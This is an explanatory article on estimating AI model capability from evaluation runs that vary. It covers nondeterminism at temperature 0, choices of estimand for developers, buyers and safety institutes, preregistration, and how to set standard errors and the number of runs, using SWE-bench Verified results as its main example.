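# Measuring what an AI model can do from evaluation runs that vary

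## What happens in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a program, answer a chemistry question or find a security hole in a website. Testers give the model a set of tasks, called a benchmark, score each result by a fixed rule and usually report the percentage of tasks the model solved. A few years ago, most of these tests were lists of questions with an answer key. Models now also work as agents, using tools over many steps. An agent might run a command, read the output and use it to choose the next command. An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when the testers have changed nothing.

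People often treat a benchmark score as a direct reading of ability. As *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* argues, it is an inference, and it rests on some prior idea of what being capable at a task means. To see what goes into the inference, it helps to look at how a single result comes about. A task is one problem with a rule for deciding whether the model has solved it. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt to the score. (The word for a run in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, is "trial".)

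### One run, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 programming tasks. Each starts from an issue on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code and report problems with it, and the agent has to change the code to resolve the issue. One task concerns Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's Paginator component splits a long list into pages, and the task is to add a way to loop over those pages directly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded runs on this task by Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

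A language model like this one takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, does everything else, including building its prompts, giving it tools, handling errors and deciding when to stop. Many sources call the harness a "scaffold". A model and a particular harness together make up a system. The harness first sends the model a prompt, which typically contains general instructions, a description of the tools and the text of the issue. The instructions can be strict. In mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small harness, each response must contain "exactly ONE bash code block with ONE command" (bash is a language for typing commands to a computer), as Gulati (2025) records in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*. If a response breaks the format, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and the run continues.

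The model writes its response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and for Claude models it is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts those numbers into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. If a token has the number $z$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is proportional to $e^{z/T}$. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens, with the numbers 2 and 1, the software picks the token with the higher number 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software skips the random draw and always picks the token with the highest number.

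In one of the Django runs, the model's first response contained some reasoning and then a tool call to search for text in a particular file. The harness ran the search and added the result to the conversation. The model then received the whole conversation and produced its next response. Bjarnason and colleagues treat a whole run as one string of text, which starts with the opening prompt and then alternates between the model's responses and the tool results until the run stops. Every token the model generates depends on all the text before it, including its own earlier output and the tool results.

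The cycle needs a stopping rule. Under mini-swe-agent, the run ends when a command prints an agreed completion marker or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost. Claude's agent software stops when the model responds without a tool call, and developers can add a cap on rounds or spending. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent asked to fix the failing tests in a file runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, then edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. That takes three rounds of tool use, so with a cap of two the run would have ended before the edit and the same model would have failed.

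Once the run has stopped, a grader decides whether it passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a program that runs software tests on the changed code, and a solution passes only if it fixes what was broken and leaves the rest working. For tasks without a clear check, testers use human graders or a second language model with written criteria. A grader can examine the conversation, the final state of the computer, or both. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the tester cares whether the reservation exists in the database.

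### Why a second run can end differently

Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on the Django task, with the same harness and the temperature at 0. The two texts matched for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. This difference in phrasing led to different first commands. One run searched only the file assumed to contain Paginator, put the new code where it broke the program, and failed. The other searched the whole directory, examined more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

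With random draws switched off, the two runs should have been identical, but they differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He, writing for the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the effect to how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks. In the paper's experiment, a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as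 "New York City". Software that kept the order of addition constant made all 1,000 texts identical, though it ran more slowly.

Testers cannot set the temperature to 0 on many leading models. Developers must omit the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation. Tools also add variation, since a command may time out in one run and finish in the next.

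Testers therefore have to treat a run's outcome as partly a matter of chance. The success probability is the chance that a run on a given task succeeds, with the model, the harness and the budget (the limit on text, time or money) all fixed. It differs from task to task, and one run reveals very little about it because a run can only pass or fail. The variation between runs does not fully average out over a whole benchmark. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated all 500 tasks ten times, the scores of a single system spread over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

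According to the research organisation Epoch AI, two evaluations with the same benchmark name can differ in the prompt, the sampling settings, the harness, the computing environment, the scoring method and the company that hosts the model. Changing any of these can alter the success probability itself, and changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than ten percentage points.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

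A failed run does not always mean the model lacks the ability. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says the most fundamental distinction in AI evaluation is between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). *PropensityBench*, a safety benchmark, measures propensities by testing whether a model would pursue harmful actions if it had the means.

According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), more of a capability helps a model succeed, or at least does no harm, while too much or too little of a propensity can hurt. The paper's example is a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with a 50% chance and \$500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A model that strongly avoids risk takes the \$10 and a reckless one gambles on the \$500, so both choose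 wrongly even if they can calculate the averages. In the paper's tests on six families of models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone.

A capability evaluation tries to measure what a model can do, separately from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Testers can observe only what the model did, so its tendencies also affect the score. For instance, OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user a question. In an automated test there may be nobody to answer, and a run that ends with a question then counts as a failure, even if the model could have completed the task after a reply.

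### Bias and variance

Statistics has terms for this kind of problem. Suppose a commuter wants to know how long the journey to work takes on average, from front door to desk. That average is the estimand, the exact quantity the commuter wants to find, stated before looking at any data. The commuter times several journeys and takes the mean. This procedure is the estimator, and its result, say 30 minutes, is the estimate.

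Another month of timing would give a slightly different estimate, because traffic varies. Variance measures how much such estimates differ. Suppose single journey times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. If the journeys are independent, the mean of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{n}$ minutes, which is 1 minute for 25 journeys and half a minute for 100.

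Now suppose that the commuter always starts the stopwatch on boarding the bus, after a 4-minute walk to the stop. The true average is 34 minutes, and the estimates gather around 30. A consistent error like this is bias. On average, the squared error of the estimate is the square of the bias plus the variance of the mean:

$$4^2 + \frac{5^2}{n} = 16 + \frac{25}{n}$$

This comes to 17 with 25 journeys and 16.25 with 100, and no number of journeys brings it below 16. Timing more journeys averages out the variation in traffic but doesn't correct for the walk. It may even do some harm, because after 100 journeys the commuter has good reason to feel sure of a figure that is 4 minutes too low.

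Running an agent more times reduces the random variation in its average score, but it doesn't correct for grader errors. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and an agent's probabilities of solving them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its average success probability is 50%. Running every task once will give a score somewhere near 50%, and averaging many runs of each task will give a closer one. But if the grader wrongly rejects one in five correct solutions, the probabilities of passing fall to 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08, which average 40%. Extra runs then bring the score closer to 40%, not 50%.

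Real errors can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key held "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Repeating the original test a hundred times would have given a stable figure near 42% without correcting any of these faults.

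### Who acts on the scores

Developers use scores to decide which changes to keep and which models to release. Bjarnason and colleagues write that a gain of three percentage points may be enough to justify a new research direction or a change that reaches millions of users. If the gain was luck, the developer spends money on something that does not work. A developer who instead drops a good idea after an unlucky run seldom discovers the mistake.

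Buyers can also misjudge a model. Qodo, a start-up that sells automated code review, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at short coding problems and did not measure its gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo had to build new tests to see the improvement. A company whose tests overstated the model's ability would instead have paid for work that the model could not do.

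Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a test understates how much a model could help someone attack a power grid, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the test overstates it, the developer may withhold a useful model or spend months on unnecessary protections, and people will take the next warning less seriously.

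Regulators have begun to build such tests into law. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties for general-purpose AI models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must assess propensities as well as capabilities. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled.

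## Deciding what the score is meant to estimate

A developer comparing two versions of a model, a company buying one and a safety institute testing it for dangerous abilities may all run the same benchmark, yet each needs a different number from it. Before collecting any results, they have to choose an estimand. The usual candidates all come from one function:

$$p(t, m, h, b)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that model $m$ succeeds on task $t$ with harness $h$ and budget $b$. Repeated runs with all four held fixed give an estimate of $p$ for that combination only, so an evaluator has to decide which combinations matter and how to aggregate their estimates.

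### Five quantities

Benchmark accuracy is the average over the $n$ tasks actually in the benchmark, with the model, harness and budget fixed:

$$A_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i, m, h, b)$$

A developer can use the score to check whether changing a model has made it worse at a fixed set of tasks that every release must handle. This requires running the model on each task enough times to average out random variation.

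Generalized accuracy replaces the fixed list with a population $P$ of similar tasks:

$$A_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\,[\,p(t, m, h, b)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}$ means the average over tasks drawn at random from $P$. We need this average to say that a model is good at graduate-level physics, and not just at the physics questions in one test. Estimating it requires many different tasks that represent the population, and extra runs on a few tasks are no substitute. Benchmarks often lack such tasks. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, over a quarter of which used whatever tasks were convenient.

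A buyer cares about one deployable system, with a particular harness $h_0$ and budget $b_0$, on the buyer's own workload $W$:

$$A_{\text{sys}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim W}\,[\,p(t, m, h_0, b_0)\,]$$

The right data are runs of that exact system on tasks from the buyer's own work. A published score from another harness is weak evidence, because the harness affects the score.

A claim about the model itself calls for an average over a population $H$ of harnesses:

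$$A_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\,[\,p(t, m, h, b)\,]$$

This suits a researcher tracking progress across models, or a developer whose customers will each build their own software around the model. The evaluator has to run several harnesses that represent what people use, because results from a single harness can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

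Finally, a safety institute may need the best performance over a stated class $C$ of harnesses and all budgets up to some limit:

$$A_{\text{best}} = \max_{h \in C,\; b \le b_{\max}} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\,[\,p(t, m, h, b)\,]$$

An attacker will try different setups and keep whichever works. To estimate the highest score that any setup in the class can reach, testers need to search the class thoroughly and then score the winner on fresh tasks, because the best of many setups scored highest partly through luck on the tasks used to pick it.

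Even this formula can underestimate an attacker's success rate, because it uses a single setup for every task. Suppose half the tasks involve websites and half involve phone apps. One harness gives success rates of 90% on websites and 30% on apps, and another gives 40% and 80%. Each averages 60%, so the best single harness scores 60%. An attacker who can tell which harness suits which task will succeed 85% of the time.

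A single set of results can settle one of these questions and mislead on another. Here are average success probabilities for two invented models on the same large benchmark:

| | Minimal harness | Buyer's harness | Expert-tuned harness | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| Model B | 40% | 55% | 79% | 58% | 79% |

The buyer should choose A, assuming the benchmark resembles the buyer's work. The safety institute should worry more about B. If it had tested only with the minimal harness, it would have concluded that B was much weaker. The average over harnesses favours A if people use all three equally often. If half of all users have the expert-tuned harness and the rest are split equally between the other two, B averages slightly higher, at 63.25% to A's 62.5%. Which model is better "on average" therefore depends on how many people use each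 harness.

### Benchmark accuracy against generalized accuracy

The names "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" follow NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as the report is titled (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), analysed results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often report one percentage without specifying which of the two accuracies they mean.

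The choice of estimand hardly affects the percentage itself, but it does affect the margin of error. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the different methods gave each model similar scores. Evaluators usually calculate the margin from how much the results vary across the benchmark, and some of this variation exists because some questions are harder than others. For generalized accuracy, these differences in difficulty are a real source of uncertainty, since another draw of questions might have been easier. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the variation between runs of the same question matters and the usual margin is too wide. NIST therefore argues that each accuracy needs its own method, and adds that a more elaborate statistical model can narrow the margin for generalized accuracy if its extra assumptions hold.

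This choice can change the result of comparing two models. NIST found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and, after thousands of runs, testers know that model A averages 60% and model B 55%. A is clearly better on these ten tasks. But A always solves one of them and B never does, while on the other nine B leads by 61% to 56%. B might easily score higher on ten new tasks of the same kind, and more runs on the original ten would not help settle which model is better at such tasks.

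### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues object to treating any of these averages as a measurement of capability. To them, a capability is a disposition, a stable property that concerns what would happen under given conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if struck hard enough. Engineers measure fragility by finding the force at which an object breaks. Likewise, a measurement of mathematical capability should show how success changes as problems become more demanding.

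They compare ordinary benchmarks to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips a piece of chocolate, a hand and several tubes of unknown liquid into the tea, and counts how many of the eight objects react. Five do, so the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea would get a higher score, so the number has some meaning. But it depends on which objects happened to be in the kitchen, and it gives no way to measure anything hotter than the tea.

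In the notation above, the proposal is to describe each task $t$ by its measurable demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation and the number of digits in each figure. The evaluator holds the model, harness and budget fixed, varies the demands and records how $p$ changes. The capability is the whole curve, or a quantity read from it, such as the largest number of steps at which success stays likely. The evaluator must define the demands before seeing the model's results. Otherwise "difficult" just means that the models failed the task, and the explanation is circular.

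Averaging the curve loses information. On an even mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, the earlier agent with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same 50% as an agent that solves every kind half the time. But the first agent is the better choice for someone with only easy tasks and the worse choice for someone with only hard ones.

A curve might also help with tasks too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that evaluators could measure harmless tasks that share demands with harmful ones and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling every sample apart. But, as they acknowledge, nobody yet has a good theory of which features make tasks hard for language models. The NIST results support this point. The difficulty labels that question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard they were for the 22 models,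 so a curve based on those labels would have used the wrong scale.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, also want evaluators to begin with theory, though theirs is a theory of how scores arise. A simplified form of their model for the score on question $i$ is:

$$\text{score}_i = \theta_i + s(\text{wording}) + r(\text{settings}) + g(\text{context}) + \text{noise}$$

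Here $\theta_i$ is the model's true performance on the question, and $s$, $r$ and $g$ are the amounts that the wording, the sampling settings and the surrounding context add to or subtract from the score. Noise averages out over repeated runs, but the other terms don't. If a benchmark words each question in only one way, a true performance of 60% with a wording that adds 10 points produces the same score as a true performance of 70% with a neutral wording. The tester has to reword the question to tell these cases apart.

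Jo and Wilson compared scores on the original wording with average scores over rewordings, using seven small open models and eight sets of questions. The two differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations, by up to 15 percentage points. The differences went in both directions, so no standard adjustment could correct them. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences were at most 8 points. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a benchmark with a single wording per question still can't establish how a model would score on average over rewordings.

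### When an average is enough

An average is enough for many decisions. If a company expects 1,000 bug reports a month, and its system solves 62% of reports like them, it can plan for about 620 fixes without knowing why the other 380 fail. Voudouris and colleagues accept that benchmark averages are useful for narrow engineering purposes. There is also some evidence that averages rank models sensibly. When Jo and Wilson estimated both average accuracy and an underlying "ability" that takes account of question difficulty, the two methods generally put the models in the same order. One exception was a Qwen model that stood out much more on ability than on accuracy, because it did well on the harder questions.

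An average works as long as the tested tasks resemble the ones that matter. If the mismatch is modest, the evaluator can easily correct for it by keeping a separate average for each difficulty group and reweighting them. On a workload of 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard tasks, for example, the first of those two agents would succeed 80% of the time, not 50%. Reweighting can't help with tasks harder than any in the test, because there are no results for them to reweight. For those, the evaluator needs a curve of success against difficulty and a reason to believe that it continues beyond the tested range. The dispositional account is most persuasive for these tasks.

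### Capability as an upper bound

In risk assessment, "capability" often means $A_{\text{best}}$, the most a model will achieve under any conditions that a stated group of people could create. Under this definition, a model that succeeds 2% of the time in ordinary use and 60% of the time in a carefully built harness has a capability of 60%.

Jo and Wilson instead average over natural wordings, so they treat an unusually helpful wording as an error to cancel out. For a risk assessor, that wording may be the most important result of the test, since an attacker could find it too. Both treatments are correct for their own estimand. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.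 It adds that elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, does not always aim at the upper bound. Someone measuring everyday reliability still has to make sure that the prompt is clear, but should put in no more effort than an ordinary user would.

The phrase "upper bound" can mislead, because a test result is usually a lower bound on a model's maximum performance. If model B scores 79% with one harness, its best performance is at least about 79%, and it might score higher with another harness. Failing to find a higher score supports a ceiling only to the extent that the elicitation was good.

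For some risks, the function should also include the people using the model. Researchers call the extra help a model gives a person "uplift". Voudouris and colleagues warn that the result of an uplift test may depend more on characteristics of the participants, such as their skill, motivation and knowledge of ways around the model's safeguards, than on the model. An uplift estimand should therefore also name the group of people. Guidance on these studies is still in draft. The consultation on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened on 24 November and runs until 22 February.

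### Fixing the estimand in advance

Medical researchers have faced the same ambiguity. Suppose some patients in a drug trial stop taking the tablets because of side effects. The researchers could count those patients' results anyway, which estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. Or they could try to estimate what would have happened if everyone had kept taking it. The two answers can differ a lot, and a company that chose between them after seeing the data could pick the more flattering one.

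In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets shared standards for drug trials, adopted the guidance E9(R1) to prevent this. Under this guidance, researchers define the estimand before the trial by specifying the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the statistic that summarises it and how they will handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts, such as stopping the tablets, that affect the outcome or what it means.

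Runs can also have intercurrent events. The server fails, the budget runs out, the model refuses, or it asks a question that nobody is there to answer. Suppose that of 100 runs, 54 pass, 36 fail and 10 stop because of a server outage. The success rate is 54% if outages count as failures and 60% if the evaluator drops those runs. A buyer whose customers will suffer the same outages should use 54%. A safety institute should rerun the ten, because an attacker would try again. Dropping them is the riskiest choice because long runs are more exposed to outages and long tasks tend to be harder, so the remaining runs may overrepresent easy tasks.

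The International Network recommends the same discipline, which it calls preregistration. Evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work with the model. They can still correct mistakes later, but readers can see what they changed.

### A specification sheet

Two official documents offer most of the entries for such a plan. One is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March, and the International Network's guide, published later that year, still refers to the draft. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators following the draft would first record the intended use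 of the results and the ability they want to measure. They would then state whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy, report the uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also treats whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice, because a model might look up the answers.

The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators record the model version, the company hosting it, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* likewise separates the system's identity from its operating conditions, such as its tools and token limit. The Network's guide also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though the number of tasks in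 each set matters more than the percentages.

The sheet below combines these entries with the clinical-trial rule on interruptions. It uses the example of an invented company that runs a booking website and is considering giving its bug reports to an agent.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent attempt every new bug report before an engineer sees it. The company will go ahead if the agent fixes at least 40%. |
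| Ability to measure | Fixing a reported bug without human help. New features and security faults are out of scope. |
| Direct measure or proxy | Direct: the tasks are real reports about the same website. |
| Estimand | $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim W}[p(t, m, h_0, b_0)]$, where $W$ is next year's bug reports. Last year's reports stand in for them. |
| Model $m$ | Exact version and hosting company; medium reasoning effort; default temperature; safeguards on. |
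| Harness $h_0$ | The company's own, version 2.3, with a command line and no internet access. |
| Budget $b_0$ | \$2 and 30 minutes per run. |
| Tasks | 200 reports drawn at random from the 1,400 that engineers closed last year. The code is private, so the model is unlikely to have seen the fixes. |
| Rule for success | The engineer's tests for the fix pass, and so do all the older tests. Engineers read 30 passing and 30 failing runs to check the grader. |
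| Runs and summary | Three runs per task. Average the runs for each task, then average the tasks. |
| Interruptions | Budget exhausted, refusal or question to the user: failure. Outage: one automatic retry, as in live use, then failure. Fault in the test computer: repair and rerun. |
| Tuning | Engineers adjust the prompt on 500 other reports. Nobody looks at the 200 until the settings are final. |
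| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval that treats the 200 tasks as a sample. |
| Permitted claim | "Fixes about X% of bug reports like last year's, for at most \$2 each." No claim about other websites, other harnesses or the model's best performance. |
| Date and changes | Two managers sign before the first scored run. Engineers log every later change with a reason. |

A safety institute testing the same model for its ability to attack computer networks would have to rewrite most of this. Its estimand would be $A_{\text{best}}$, and it would replace the single harness with a class of harnesses, such as any that five skilled programmers could build in a month. It would probably rerun interrupted attempts, and switch off the safeguards if it expected attackers to get around them. Since it can't attack a real power grid, its tasks would be proxies, and it would have to explain on the sheet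 why success on them corresponds to real danger.

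## How many tasks and how many runs

The booking company plans to give its agent 200 bug reports, three times each. Whether that is enough depends on the standard error, which is how much the final percentage would typically vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation. An unbiased estimate usually falls within about two standard errors of the true value. Extra runs reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy much more than that of generalized accuracy.

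### Two standard errors

Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. On a task with success probability $p$, the result of one run has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 if $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 if $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero if the agent always passes or always fails. If runs are independent, averaging $m$ of them divides the variance by $m$. Averaging over $N$ tasks means adding up $N$ of these variances and dividing by $N^2$. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so there is no other source of variation:

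$$\text{SE}_{\text{bench}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}[p(1-p)]}{Nm}}$$

For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks is a second source of variation. If $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the success probabilities across the population of tasks, drawing $N$ of them at random adds $\text{Var}(p)/N$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gen}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p) + \text{mean}[p(1-p)]/m}{N}}$$

Take the earlier agent, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. The mean of $p(1-p)$ is $(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3 = 0.143$, and $\text{Var}(p)$ is $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3 = 0.107$. With 500 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

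| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The values in the first column keep shrinking as $m$ grows, but those in the second can't fall below $\sqrt{0.107/500}$, or about 1.5 points, because $m$ divides only one of the two terms in their formula. After ten runs per task, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from which 500 tasks happened to be in the benchmark.

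An evaluator who can afford 5,000 runs and has plenty of tasks should therefore try 5,000 tasks once each, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points for generalized accuracy, and not 500 tasks ten times each, which gives 1.6. Usually, though, somebody has to write the tasks. If a new task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, the most economical number of runs per task is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r} \times \frac{\text{mean}[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}}$$

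*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median price of \$163 for one pass through a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, or \$3.26 per run of a single task. If a new task cost \$100 to write and check, the formula would give about six runs per task.

Evaluators don't know the values of $p$ in practice, but they can estimate both errors from the results. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the runs of each task, takes the standard deviation of the $N$ averages and divides by $\sqrt{N}$. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator measures how much runs of the same task differ, which requires at least two runs per task. A common shortcut is to run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores, but this estimate of the error is very noisy. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs from *Measuring all the noises of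 LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the shortcut's variance was about 500 times that of the task-by-task method.

Treating all $Nm$ runs as separate tasks and using the textbook formula for a percentage can give a standard error that is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent solved 19.5% of 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks, for which the textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. But over two such sessions, the agent failed 83 of the tasks all eight times and solved 10 all eight times. Because results varied so little within tasks, the standard error for benchmark accuracy was only 1.01 points. The same figures imply a standard error of about 3.0 points for generalized accuracy.

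If the booking company's bug reports vary in difficulty as much as the tasks in the invented example, 200 tasks with three runs each give a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval of about 5.4 points either way. A score of 50% would clear the company's 40% bar, but 43% would be too close to tell.

### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published the results of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra training in programming called DeepSWE-preview, and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at 0. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the twelve configurations. The table gives the average score in per cent and the standard deviation of the ten single-run scores.

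| Model | nano-agent, recommended | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym, recommended | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. If one team had published the lowest score and another the highest, the same system would have appeared to improve by five points.

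These gaps are about what the first formula predicts, since ten draws from a bell curve span roughly three standard deviations on average. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a mean $p(1-p)$ of about 0.11, not far from the invented agent's 0.143. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, one run per task gives standard errors of about 1.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.1 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs per task reduce these to about 0.5 and 1.6.

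### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

In all six pairs of configurations, the scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting. Runs did stay identical for longer at temperature 0. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 with DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 with Qwen3-32B, but even the later positions fell within the first 1% of a run.

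Server load, which Thinking Machines identified, is only one cause of variation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on two types of chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes. All three choices can change the order of additions, and the number format determines how much that order affects the result through rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1. On one setup, a model's top candidates for the next token were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model picked a different word.

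Across the twelve setups, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. A tester who controls the machines can use this extra precision, but one who uses a company's servers usually can't choose the chips or the number format.

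Making runs perfectly repeatable might make the estimate worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives an example with true/false questions. Suppose that at the normal temperature the questions' success probabilities $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every $p$ becomes 0 or 1 and $\text{Var}(p)$ rises to 1/4. The runs no longer vary, but the part of the error that extra runs can't remove is $\sqrt{3}$ times as large.

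Lowering the temperature can also change what is measured. DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other when the temperature was lowered. If customers will use a model at temperature 1, its score at temperature 0 is a biased estimate of the performance they will get, even if that score is stable across runs.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models have attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. For two models like the invented agent, with one run on each of 500 tasks, that is 3.2 points. If both models attempted the same tasks, evaluators can get a smaller standard error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and much of that effect cancels in the difference.

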